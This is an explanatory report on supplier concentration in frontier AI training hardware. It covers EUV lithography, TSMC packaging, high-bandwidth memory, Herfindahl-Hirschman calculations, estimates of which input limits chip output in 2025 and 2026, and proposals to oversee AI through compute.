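# Supply chain concentration and multi-sourcing in frontier AI training compute

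## What a training cluster is made of and who makes the parts

Developers train frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, on clusters, which are large sets of specialised processors linked by a fast network to work as one machine. These processors, called AI chips or accelerators, do the arithmetic of neural networks far faster than ordinary computer processors. Very few companies make them, though many own or rent them, and at some stages of manufacture a single company supplies the whole world. Economists call this supply chain concentration. AI developers now buy several makes of chip, a form of multi-sourcing (getting the same kind of input from more than one supplier), but most of those chips still pass through the same factories.

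### What training does with the hardware

A neural network is a long list of numbers, called weights, and training searches for weights that produce good outputs. In each training step, the cluster runs a batch of examples through the network, measures the error and works out how each weight should change. A frontier model is too large for one chip, and one chip would take too long to process the data, so engineers split both across many chips. Some chips hold different parts of the model, while others hold copies of the same part and process different examples. The chips exchange partial results many times in each step, and the next step cannot begin until they have combined them. A slow link or a failed chip can therefore hold up thousands of chips. A large run repeats these steps for weeks or months.

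*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes clusters of tens of thousands of AI chips, including one with 20,000 NVIDIA H100s. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so the whole cluster draws more than 25 megawatts before networking, storage and cooling. Clusters have grown since. NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Review* describes networking that can link up to hundreds of thousands of computing nodes. It also reports that customers have installed nearly 9 gigawatts of capacity with Blackwell, the chip generation NVIDIA launched in fiscal 2025. Training uses only part of that capacity, because companies also run finished models for their users on these chips. NVIDIA reports that this work, called inference, has overtaken training as the larger load.

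### From a design to a finished chip

Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, traces an Nvidia chip through the supply chain. Nvidia's engineers decide what the chip has to do, plan its architecture and test the design in simulation, but Nvidia does not manufacture it. Chip designers need specialised software, which comes mainly from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA. They also often license ready-made design blocks, and Arm is the main licensor of processor cores. Nvidia and its rival AMD sell AI chips to any buyer, while the large cloud companies design chips for their own data centres. Google develops its TPU with Broadcom. Amazon's Annapurna Labs develops Trainium with outside partners such as Marvell and Alchip, according to the *Methodology* for chip component data from Epoch AI, a research group that gathers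 statistics on AI. Microsoft has Maia, and in China Huawei and Alibaba have their own accelerators. Design takes little machinery, but OECD's *Understanding the semiconductor value chain* attributes to it about half of the value that the semiconductor industry adds.

The finished design goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. The foundry's machines build the circuit layer by layer on a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, chemicals wash away part of the coating, and other machines etch the bare areas or deposit new material there. The finest layers need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines that use it. EUV lithography took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Sastry and colleagues note that some analysts believe a foundry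 could make high-end chips without EUV, though at a significant loss of efficiency.

Besides EUV machines, a factory needs equipment for etching, deposition, cleaning and inspection, and no type can replace another. This equipment comes chiefly from Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA. Shin-Etsu and SUMCO supply wafers, and JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo supply light-sensitive coatings. ASML itself depends on specialised makers of optics and lasers. Marciniak, citing OECD figures, writes that making a chip can involve more than a thousand process steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals.

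Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the leading foundry for advanced chips. Nvidia also lists Samsung among its foundries, and Intel is trying to win outside customers for its factories. In China, SMIC mostly uses older generations of the technology, along with some advanced ones. The leading AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all contain silicon of the "3-nanometre" or "5-nanometre" generation, which TSMC makes, according to Epoch AI. (These names once referred to the size of features on the chip but no longer do.) Each wafer yields dozens of usable processors, or dies.

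An AI processor would sit idle much of the time if data reached it at the speed of ordinary memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) delivers data faster by stacking several memory dies and placing the stack right beside the processor. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make it. Newer chips carry much more HBM. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 on the H200.

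Advanced packaging then joins processor and memory on one base. TSMC's version is CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. The die and the memory stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with short, dense wiring. Conventional packaging cannot pack the connections closely enough for a modern AI chip, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). A packaging failure can ruin both the processor and the memory. Other companies, including ASE and Amkor, assemble and test chips, and Ibiden and Shinko make the substrates underneath. The OECD attributes only about 5 per cent of the industry's value added to assembly, testing and packaging, but that estimate goes back to a 2021 study of semiconductors in general and is a poor guide to AI chips, whose speed and power use depend heavily on packaging.

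Epoch AI assumes that the foundry completes the processor die about ten weeks before the finished chip is sold, and that packaging begins about eight weeks before the sale. An interruption in packaging would therefore affect buyers roughly two months later, or later if the seller had stock.

### From chip to working cluster

Contract manufacturers mount the packaged chips on boards and build the boards into servers and racks. NVIDIA names Hon Hai (better known as Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet as its contractors. Quanta and Wiwynn do similar work, and Dell and Supermicro sell servers under their own brands. Outsiders find this part of the chain harder to follow than chipmaking. It involves many components, and *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) reports that some of the work is done in countries near the data centres, such as Mexico.

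Switches, adapters and optical links from Nvidia, Broadcom, Arista and others connect the servers. The cluster also needs a building with enough electricity and cooling. Most such buildings belong to hyperscalers, the few companies that own data centres on the largest scale (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle). Several of them use part of their capacity for their own models and rent out the rest. Programmers use Nvidia's chips through its CUDA software platform, so a developer who changes to another maker's chips may have to rewrite code and retrain engineers.

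These parts all have to arrive together. NVIDIA warns investors that a shortage of any one component in a data centre can hold back sales of the rest, and says this has happened. It has also faced lead times of more than twelve months and has paid deposits and premiums to secure supply.

### Five terms for dependence on suppliers

A company single-sources an input when it buys it from only one supplier, by choice or because no other exists. Every foundry that prints with EUV light single-sources its EUV machines from ASML. Nvidia multi-sources its memory, which it buys from SK hynix, Micron and Samsung. A new supplier becomes a second source only after the buyer has tested its part and approved it for use in the buyer's product, a process called qualification, which takes time.

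A bottleneck is the input that limits output at a given moment. Epoch AI estimates that packaging was the bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded its CoWoS packaging lines, and memory became the bottleneck during 2025.

A chokepoint is a stage where one or a few suppliers could withhold an input that others cannot soon replace. Gallium is an example from outside the chip industry itself. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, counts this metal among the inputs to chips, and nearly all of it comes from China. The Chinese government began requiring licences to export gallium in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024, and the price outside China rose sharply.

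Writers often use "bottleneck" and "chokepoint" interchangeably, and one stage can be both, as CoWoS was in 2024, but the remedies differ. More capacity relieves a bottleneck even if it comes from the same supplier, whereas a chokepoint remains until buyers have another supplier, a substitute or a large enough stockpile.

An input's price is often a poor guide to the danger of depending on it. Akimitsu uses the standard result that if an input makes up a share θ of a product's unit cost, a 1 per cent rise in the input's price raises that cost by about θ per cent. An input that makes up a thousandth of the cost could double in price and add only a tenth of a per cent, but the manufacturer cannot make the product without it, so the threat is the loss of supply. This argument fits gallium well but memory much less well. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 HBM made up about two-thirds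 of the component cost of leading AI chips, so memory buyers have to worry about both price and supply.

A shared dependency is a supplier that several seemingly separate sources all rely on. A developer who trains on both Nvidia GPUs and Google TPUs has two chip suppliers, but both rely on TSMC. The second chip designer protects the buyer against a flaw in the first one's product, or against a seller that raises its prices or serves other customers first. It offers no protection if an earthquake stops TSMC's factories in Taiwan. Marciniak's conclusion that a second designer "does little" when both use the same foundry, packaging line or memory supplier is therefore too harsh as a general verdict.

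### Why AI oversight looks to chips

This supply chain also matters to people who want governments or international bodies to oversee frontier AI. Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, argue that AI development can be overseen more effectively through computing power, or compute, than through data or algorithms. They base this argument on four properties of compute.

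Outsiders can usually find a large cluster because it fills a building the size of several football fields, needs permits and draws as much power as tens of thousands of homes. An owner might still hide one underground or inside another industrial site, or spread a training run over many smaller sites. Outsiders also can't tell what a data centre's computers are working on just by seeing the building.

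Compute is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Data and algorithms are harder to restrict because anyone who has a copy can make another at almost no cost. For example, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

Compute can also be measured in a way that a research team's talent cannot, because inspectors can count chips and each chip model has a known speed, memory and link capacity.

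The supply chain for AI training chips is concentrated, so an authority that wanted to track new chips would have to deal with only a few companies at several stages. A newcomer could not quickly build a secret factory of the same standard as the existing ones.

The group rates compute "high" on all four properties and rates data, algorithms and talent no higher than "medium" on any, though these ratings are judgements, not measurements. The case is stronger for training frontier models than for using them. Someone with a finished model can run a copy on relatively few chips, and some specialised models could be dangerous even though they need little compute to train or run.

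Later proposals build on the fourth property in particular. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have monitors start with memory production, die fabrication, packaging, testing and server assembly, along with EUV machines. It treats such monitoring as feasible, but cautions that China has an emerging supply chain of its own. The same concentration puts chip buyers at risk, because losing the few factories that inspectors could watch would stop deliveries. A second maker of EUV machines, or a full rival to CoWoS, would make buyers safer but give inspectors more places to watch.

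### The questions for an assessor

Anyone who has to assess these dependencies, or wants to use them, needs answers to the following questions. The later questions build on the earlier ones.

1. How few suppliers does each stage have, and how reliable are the figures?
2. Which input limits the output of AI chips now, and which is likely to limit it next?
3. Who sells the networks that join the chips, and do they tie a buyer to one make?
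4. How much work and time does it take to move a training run to another maker's chips?
5. How independent of one another are the suppliers that a developer has signed up?
6. How long would it take to build a second source for fabrication, packaging or memory?
7. What can states achieve by restricting exports of chips and of the machines that make them?
8. How many AI chips exist, and who has them?
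9. Can an outsider verify a training run that used several makes of chip?
10. Who is able to stop a run, and by what means?
11. At which stages are many suppliers desirable, and at which few?

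## How to measure how few suppliers a stage has

Three companies make high-bandwidth memory, but one of them sells more than half of it, so counting suppliers makes the market look less concentrated than it is. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) accounts for suppliers' sizes by adding up the squares of their market shares. With shares in per cent, a monopoly scores 10,000 and a market of a hundred equal suppliers scores 100. The US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission use the index to judge mergers, and Akimitsu has calculated it for much of the AI supply chain.

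### From a market to an index

Concentration is easy to calculate, but the result depends heavily on how the assessor defines the market. Two suppliers belong in the same market if a buyer could switch between them fairly easily. Akimitsu therefore treats each production step that has few or no ready substitutes as a separate market.

Defining a market too broadly can hide dependence on one supplier. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* gives three shares for TSMC in 2024: more than 60 per cent of all foundry contracts, 90 per cent of contracts for the most advanced chips and, according to TSMC's management, 99 per cent of AI accelerators. TSMC's squared share alone comes to at least 3,600 in the first market, 8,100 in the second and 9,801 in the third. A designer of AI chips cannot use a foundry that makes only older chips, so 3,600 is too low a measure of the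 concentration it faces. The 9,801 may be too high, because it reflects only current production and ignores advanced Samsung factories that a designer might use instead.

Next, the assessor decides what to count as one supplier. Firms are the natural unit for questions about prices and contracts. The unit should be the country for export bans, which can hit every firm in a country at once, and the factory site for fires, earthquakes and power cuts. A monopolist with four equal factories far apart scores 10,000 by firm but only 2,500 by site. Akimitsu counts by firm or by country. His index for the developers of frontier models is near 500 by firm but above 5,000 by country, because most are American or Chinese.

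The shares must all refer to the same period and the same quantity, whether revenue, units or capacity. They must also be calculated from the right total. Akimitsu normally divides each supplier's output by the published total for the whole market. Dividing by the sum of the suppliers on his list would overstate every share whenever the list was incomplete.

High-bandwidth memory makes a good worked example because three firms hold the entire market. Akimitsu takes his figures from Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, and prints only the largest share, about 57 per cent, which belongs to SK hynix. The other two shares have to make up the remaining 43 per cent, and 22 and 21 reproduce his index:

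57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same value. Here that number is 2.4, so the three memory makers offer buyers somewhat less choice than three equal firms would. SK hynix contributes more than three-quarters of the index.

Grouping the same shares by each firm's home country raises the index to about 6,600, the equivalent of one and a half countries with equal shares. The two South Korean firms, SK hynix and Samsung, together hold 78 or 79 per cent, and Micron holds the rest. An assessor worried about an earthquake would instead need to know where the firms' factories are.

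Many sources name the large suppliers and group the rest as "other". Akimitsu includes this remainder in the market total but adds no squared term for it, as if it consisted of countless tiny firms, so his index is a lower bound. For packaging, where TSMC has 90 per cent, he reports 90² = 8,100. Even if one firm held the other 10 per cent, the index would be only 8,200. The omission can matter more in cloud computing, where the three largest firms hold 63 per cent. Including ten more firms with 3.7 per cent each would add 137 points.

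The last step is to state how good the data are. Akimitsu gives each figure one of four labels:

- "Measured" figures come from a primary count or an official statistic.
- "Derived" figures are calculations from measured components.
- "Modeled" figures are documented estimates with stated assumptions.
- "Proxy" figures stand in for something that he could not observe. His cloud figure is a proxy because it uses revenue in place of installed computing capacity.

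Several of the figures for the chip stages are estimates by analysts and trade trackers, not audited counts, so the last digits of an index such as 4,174 mean little. If SK hynix's true share of the memory market were 60 per cent and its two rivals had 20 per cent each, the index would be 4,400.

### Akimitsu's figures for July 2026

The table shows the stages for which Akimitsu gives a full index by firm. The last column is 10,000 divided by the index.

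| Stage | Leading share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (SK hynix) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

These values are as of July 2026 but use market data from 2025. The cloud data come from Synergy Research Group and the design software and packaging data from TrendForce, both market research firms. The value for EUV lithography follows from ASML having no competitor. The OECD also says ASML has no competitor, and it puts SK hynix at more than half of the memory market. It notes that little public information exists on market shares in packaging, so the packaging value of 8,100 is less reliable than its place in the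 table suggests.

Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market with an index above 1,800 is "highly concentrated". Every stage in the table except cloud infrastructure is above that threshold, but the threshold is a convention. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the agencies used 1,800 from 1982 to 2010, raised it to 2,500, and returned to 1,800 in 2023. Design software, at 2,030, would have been below the previous threshold. The agencies also use the threshold for a narrower purpose, to decide whether a merger is presumptively illegal, and they consider how much the merger would raise the index. The equivalent number of firms is more useful to a chip buyer.

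Akimitsu concludes that concentration rises upstream, from AI models towards chips, machines and raw materials. This is true when cloud services are compared with packaging or EUV machines, but concentration does not rise steadily across the chip stages. For example, design software comes before any manufacturing but scores only half as high as memory. For wafers and factory equipment, Akimitsu gives only the combined share of the five largest firms, which is 90 per cent for wafers and 70 per cent for equipment.

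A combined share still sets a minimum for the index, because the sum of the squares is smallest when the shares are equal. Five wafer makers with 18 per cent each would give 1,620, and five equipment makers with 14 per cent each would give 980. The real values are probably higher. The equipment figure also has a more basic flaw, because it treats machines that cannot replace one another as one market. A separate index for each type of machine would be much more useful to a chipmaker.

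### Why Nvidia has 86 per cent in one count and 65 in another

Akimitsu credits a single firm, evidently Nvidia, with about 86 per cent of AI accelerators. That gives an index of at least 7,396, which is not far from a monopoly. Epoch AI puts Nvidia at about 65 per cent of the world's cumulative AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and Google at about 18 per cent. These shares give an index between 4,549 and 4,838, depending on how the other designers divide the remaining 17 per cent. An index in that range is equivalent to slightly more than two firms of equal size.

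Epoch AI measures chips by their computing power, which it expresses as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s. According to its *AI Chip Users Documentation*, the conversion divides a chip's theoretical maximum number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion. Amazon's Trainium2 counts as about two-thirds of an H100. Epoch AI then adds up the chips that designers sold or kept for their own use over several years, regardless of price. The conversion ignores differences in memory and software, and Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training.

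Akimitsu does not say whether the 86 per cent is a share of revenue, units or capacity. He also gives two sources for it. In the text he cites a 2021 report on the semiconductor supply chain by Khan, Mann and Peterson, but in the note under his table he cites analysts' estimates for 2025.

If it is a share of revenue, prices explain most of the gap. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia charged about $25,600 for an H100 or H200 in 2025. It cites an estimate that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000, or roughly $6,000 per H100-equivalent. If a data centre got half its computing power from each type of chip, Nvidia would receive about four-fifths of the money spent on chips.

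Epoch AI's revenue figures give a similar result. Nvidia earned $111 billion from AI computing products between February and October 2025. Google spent about $12 billion on TPUs in all of 2025, and AMD earned roughly $4.6 billion from AI chips in the first nine months. Nvidia accounts for about 87 per cent of the total, although the periods differ slightly and the total leaves out Amazon and Huawei.

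The OECD puts Nvidia's share at more than 80 per cent, but of a narrower market, graphics processors (GPUs) used for AI. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are not GPUs, so that market excludes both companies.

The right choice among these shares depends on the buyer. A company that wants to own its chips has had little access to Google's and Amazon's designs, because both firms have mostly kept the chips in their own data centres and rented out time on them. Its market is close to the one the OECD measures. Google has recently decided to sell TPUs directly as well, and Epoch AI expects deliveries to begin in 2026. A developer willing to rent can already use TPUs and Trainium, so capacity shares describe its position better. Developers in China face a different market, where exports of Nvidia's chips are restricted and domestic suppliers are strong. The OECD cites an estimate for 2025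 that gives Nvidia 54 per cent of that market and Huawei 28 per cent, which puts the index at 3,700 or more.

Epoch AI's data show Nvidia's share of capacity falling from 100 per cent in 2022 to 65 per cent by the end of 2025, but part of this fall is an artefact of when the data begin to cover each designer. They include Nvidia's chips from 2022, Google's TPUs only from 2023, and Amazon's and Huawei's chips only from 2024. Nvidia had 100 per cent in 2022 because the data contained no other designer, although Google was already using TPUs and had previewed the fourth generation in May of that year. A comparison of chip designers should start no earlier than 2024. Epoch AI starts its own comparison of the largest chip owners in that year because less than a year of earlier data makes the totals unstable.

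Sales in a single quarter reflect the current market better than a cumulative total. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* lists shipments for the last quarter of 2025 in H100-equivalents: 2.96 million from Nvidia, 976,000 from Google, 226,000 from AMD, 221,000 from Amazon and 132,000 from Huawei. Nvidia's share of this total is 65.5 per cent and Google's is nearly 22 per cent, and the index is about 4,820. Google's share was rising, since its cumulative share was 18 per cent. Nvidia's share of new capacity was almost the same as its share of the existing stock, which suggests that its share had stopped falling by the end of 2025.

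Differences of a few percentage points are within the margin of error. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. A month later Amazon disclosed about 1.4 million, and Epoch AI corrected its figure. The error was about 0.7 million H100-equivalents, nearly 4 per cent of the roughly 20 million that Epoch AI estimates all designers had sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI also leaves out some designers, including Meta, Microsoft and Cerebras, whose chips it believes make up less than a tenth of the world's capacity.

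### Replacement time and market power

The index uses only market shares at one moment, so it does not show how quickly a new supplier could enter. The only maker of a simple bracket would score 10,000, even if any machine shop could copy the bracket within a month. ASML also scores 10,000, but Nikon and Canon, both experienced makers of lithography machines, have not managed to bring an EUV machine into use. An assessor has to find out separately how long a new supplier would need to build a factory and pass a buyer's tests. For the most advanced foundries, the OECD says construction alone takes years.

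The index also omits spare capacity. If SK hynix stopped deliveries, Samsung and Micron would have to raise their combined output to 2.3 times its present level to fill the gap. If the smallest of the three stopped, the other two would need to produce about 27 per cent more. Whether they could depends on whether they have idle production lines and on which of their products the chip designers have already approved.

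Akimitsu argues that a high index at one of these stages reflects a real bottleneck, because he defines each market around a step that users cannot avoid. But his choice of market already establishes that the input is hard to replace, so the index adds only how few firms supply it. A high index also cannot show which stage currently limits output, since a monopolist may have spare capacity.

Economists have also warned against inferring market power, the ability to keep prices above the competitive level, from a concentration figure alone. Akimitsu reports their objections fairly. Berry, Gaynor and Scott Morton (2019) reject this inference and want each industry studied individually. Shapiro (2019) points out that competition itself can make a market more concentrated, when an efficient firm wins customers. Benkard, Yurukoglu and Zhang (2026) show that measured concentration depends heavily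 on how the market is defined. Other research had found that most US industries became more concentrated after the late 1990s, but their study of narrowly defined product markets found that the median concentration index fell between 1994 and 2019.

Akimitsu accepts that a firm with a high share may be unable to raise its price if new suppliers can enter easily or if the buyer is powerful. The chip industry has powerful buyers. According to an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by Epoch AI, Amazon leaves its design partners on Trainium far less profit than Broadcom makes on Google's TPUs.

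Profit margins are more direct evidence of market power than market shares are. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's gross margin at about 75 per cent and Broadcom's on TPUs at around 60 per cent. Nvidia's margin suggests the company can charge well above what its chips cost to make, but gross margins also have to cover research and design.

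## How to find the input that limits chip production

A concentration index does not identify the bottleneck. To find it, an assessor converts the supply of each input into the number of chips it would allow. Every AI chip needs processor dies, packaging and memory, and a surplus of one cannot make up for a lack of another. Output therefore cannot exceed the smallest of three numbers:

- logic wafers × the number of chips that one wafer's working dies can supply
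- packaging wafers × packages per wafer
- memory supply ÷ memory per chip

Logic wafers carry the processor dies, and packaging wafers carry the interposers for CoWoS. According to Epoch AI, typically 50 to 85 per cent of the dies on an advanced wafer pass their tests. Packaging failures waste dies and memory as well as interposers, so they lower all three limits by the same percentage and do not change which is lowest.

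### A worked example for 2025

Epoch AI estimates that the supply available for AI chips in 2025 was 580,000 to 625,000 packaging wafers, about $31.6 billion of HBM, and 3.2 to 3.5 million 3- to 5-nanometre logic wafers. Suppose all of this had gone into Nvidia's B300, which has 288 gigabytes of memory.

The cost of a chip's parts shows roughly how much of each input it needs. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the 192 gigabytes of HBM in a B200 at $2,900, or about $15 per gigabyte. At that price, the HBM in a B300, a later chip of the same Blackwell generation, costs about $4,300. Packaging a B200 costs $1,100, and a packaging wafer of the type used for Blackwell costs about $17,000, so one wafer packages about 15 chips. The processor dies account for less than 15 per cent of the B200's total cost, so a logic wafer priced at $18,500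 must supply at least 19 chips. The table uses the B200's packaging and logic figures for the B300, on the assumption that both chips need the same amounts.

| Input | Supply for 2025 | B300s possible | B200s possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | $31.6 billion | 7.3 million | 11 million |
| Packaging | 580,000–625,000 wafers | 8.7–9.4 million | 8.7–9.4 million |
| Advanced logic | 3.2–3.5 million wafers | over 60 million | over 60 million |

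If Nvidia had made only B300s, memory would have run out first, whereas if it had made only B200s, packaging would have. Memory becomes the limit somewhere between about 225 and 240 gigabytes per chip, so a designer's choice of memory size was enough to determine whether the memory makers' supply or TSMC's packaging capacity limited production. Because the two limits are so close, relieving only one would have helped only a little. For example, doubling the memory supply would have raised B300 output by 19 to 28 per cent before packaging ran out.

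The gap is also small compared with the errors in the data. If HBM had cost $12.60 per gigabyte instead of $15, memory would have allowed 8.7 million B300s, the same as the lower packaging estimate. Actual production was a mix of chips with different packages and memory sizes. When memory is measured in dollars, a price rise makes the same number of gigabytes look like a larger supply, so anyone who repeats the calculation for 2026 needs that year's prices.

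The logic limit of over 60 million chips is theoretical, because makers of phones, PCs and networking chips buy most of those wafers. AI chips used about 12 per cent of them, enough for 7 to 8 million chips of this size. AI chip designers had little reason to outbid phone makers for more wafers, because they could not package the extra dies or equip them with memory.

### How Epoch AI estimates what each designer used

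Companies do not publish how many wafers go into their AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates this from sales. It divides each designer's chip revenue by estimated prices to get the number of chips, then uses each model's die size, package size and memory to calculate the wafers, packaging and memory used. For Nvidia and AMD, it adds chips and parts in stock, which have used supply but do not yet appear in sales. Nvidia's accounts for January 2026 listed $21.4 billion of inventory. Epoch AI does not make this adjustment for Google and Amazon, so it probably understates their use.

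A chip's parts enter production months before the chip is sold. In its annual estimate, Epoch AI assumes that the foundry makes the dies about 16 weeks before shipment and that packaging, which also uses up the memory, happens about 8 weeks before. Chips shipped in 2025 therefore used logic wafers from about September 2024 to August 2025 and packaging from about November 2024 to November 2025. TSMC's packaging capacity nearly doubled during 2025, so this earlier packaging window contains fewer wafers than the calendar year. The ten-week lag in Epoch AI's quarterly estimates is measured from the completion of the wafer.

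The supply figures are estimates too. TSMC does not disclose its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI uses analysts' figures for the end of each year and assumes steady growth in between. It derives the number of logic wafers from TSMC's revenue and the size of the memory market from Micron's published figures.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* uses a Monte Carlo simulation to estimate each designer's share of supply. It gives each uncertain quantity, such as a wafer price or a yield, a range and a most likely value. A computer then picks a random value for every quantity and calculates the shares, and does this 10,000 times. The median result is the estimate, and the range that contains 90 per cent of the results shows its uncertainty. This range covers errors in the listed quantities but not mistakes in the model itself, such as the missing stocks at Google and Amazon.

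Comparing Epoch AI's estimates with those from other sources gives a rough idea of the total error. Its estimates of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2025 are 4 to 13 per cent higher than SemiAnalysis's, depending on the quarter. Epoch AI estimates 81,000 packaging wafers for Google's TPUs, while JP Morgan estimates 96,000 for Broadcom, which may include chips for other customers. Epoch AI's annual totals are more reliable than its quarterly ones, which depend heavily on the assumed lags and on how it assigns stocks to particular months.

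### Four designers' share of the supply

Epoch AI finds that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity in 2025 and more than 90 per cent of its HBM by value, but only about 12 per cent of advanced logic. Epoch AI reports a lower packaging share, 80 to 85 per cent, in its introduction to the same data.

The lower figure is for packaging after the shortage had eased. In Epoch AI's quarterly data, the four designers used 98 per cent of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99 per cent in the first quarter of 2025, then 83, 86 and 84 per cent in the next three quarters. Their share for all of 2025 was about 87 per cent.

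The different time windows can explain most of the remaining gap between 87 per cent and "more than 90". The quarterly data imply a supply of about 644,000 packaging wafers in calendar 2025, of which the four designers used about 560,000. The same 560,000 would be 90 to 97 per cent of the 580,000 to 625,000 wafers in the earlier window. For most purposes 87 per cent is the better figure for 2025, while 84 per cent applies to the end of the year.

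A high share does not prove that an input is scarce. CoWoS and HBM have few uses outside AI, so AI chip designers would buy most of the output even in a glut. The part that the four designers did not use may not be spare either, because it includes errors in the estimates and purchases by companies that Epoch AI does not track, such as Meta, Microsoft and Huawei. The shares do show how much AI chip designers could have gained by outbidding other industries, which was a great deal for logic and very little for memory. Epoch AI therefore calls logic a "softer constraint".

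Evidence of a shortage has to come from order books, prices and inventories. For 2025, this evidence supports Epoch AI's conclusion that packaging and memory were the main limits. TSMC's chief executive repeatedly described its CoWoS packaging as sold out through 2025 and into 2026, and SK hynix and Micron had sold all the high-bandwidth memory they could make in 2025.

### From packaging to memory

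TSMC eased the packaging bottleneck of late 2024 and early 2025 by raising its CoWoS capacity from about 39,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to about 66,000 at the end of 2025. But according to industry reports cited by Epoch AI, by mid-2025 stocks were building up in the older variant, CoWoS-S, while CoWoS-L, which Nvidia needs for Blackwell, remained scarce. An assessor who looked only at total CoWoS capacity would have missed the shortage affecting Nvidia's newest chips.

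Memory became scarcer over the same period because each new chip needed much more of it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, less than a third of what a B300 has. The HBM market roughly doubled, from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, but Nvidia's use nearly tripled, from about $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion. US restrictions on HBM exports to China, in force from December 2024, left more for American designers, but their demand soon absorbed it. The four designers' share of HBM rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97 per cent in the last quarter of 2025. The estimate for the whole of 2025, about 90 per cent, is more reliable than the quarterly figure, because Epoch AI assigns much of Nvidia's year-end stock to the last quarter.

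### The limit in late 2026

All three inputs were in short supply in October 2026, and memory was probably still the scarcest. SK hynix told investors on 28 October that its HBM and ordinary memory (DRAM) were effectively sold out through 2029. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026) reports that this includes volumes still under negotiation. Signed contracts with 14 large customers cover more than half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028. Kim Ki-tae, the company's head of HBM sales, said customers want more than twice as much as it can supply, according to The Tribune's *SK hynix sells out AI memory chips through 2029*. The company expects the shortage to last through 2030.

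SK hynix has an interest in making demand look strong, and some buyers may be asking several suppliers for the same memory. The company's profits are stronger evidence of high demand, because it kept almost 80 per cent of its third-quarter revenue as operating profit. One wafer of HBM takes up as much factory capacity as three wafers of standard server memory, according to *Masters of the Supply Chain* (Bajarin, 2026), so shifting more production to HBM would help AI chip designers only at the expense of other memory buyers.

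Chip designers have also begun to accept less memory per accelerator. 董静 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, reports that some SK hynix customers, rumoured to include Nvidia, are replacing 12-layer HBM stacks with 8-layer ones to build more accelerators from the same supply. With identical memory dies, the change cuts each stack's capacity by a third and yields 50 per cent more stacks. A B300 with 8-layer stacks would have 192 gigabytes, as much as a B200, and the 2025 example shows that packaging would then become the limit again. SK hynix expects larger dies in the next generation to make up for much of the lost capacity.

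Estimates of the packaging shortage differ. *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* (techsoda, 2026) cites TrendForce's projection that the CoWoS shortfall will shrink from about 20 per cent early in 2026 to about 10 per cent by the end of the year, with capacity reaching 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month. Industry estimates in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* put capacity at over 106,000 a month in 2026 and the target for 2027 at 227,000. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs* (2026) quotes a Taiwanese newspaper's figures of more than 130,000 and 200,000. The estimates may differ partly because some give capacity at the end of the year and others an average over it. The reported price increase of 10 to 20 per cent, which TSMC has not confirmed, suggests that packaging remains scarce despite the expansion.

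techsoda argues that the real limit is no longer capacity but Nvidia's approval of memory suppliers. This would be convincing if unapproved suppliers had memory to spare. In May 2026, however, Epoch AI described all three HBM makers as effectively sold out. Approval decides which memory maker gets Nvidia's orders, but it does little to increase the total while every maker is at its limit.

Testing may also come to limit production. Tom's Hardware reports that a Blackwell chip takes three to four times as long to test as a chip from Nvidia's previous generation, and that its successor, Rubin, could take up to seven times as long. If testers became scarce, the calculation would need a fourth term, the available tester hours divided by the tester hours needed per chip.

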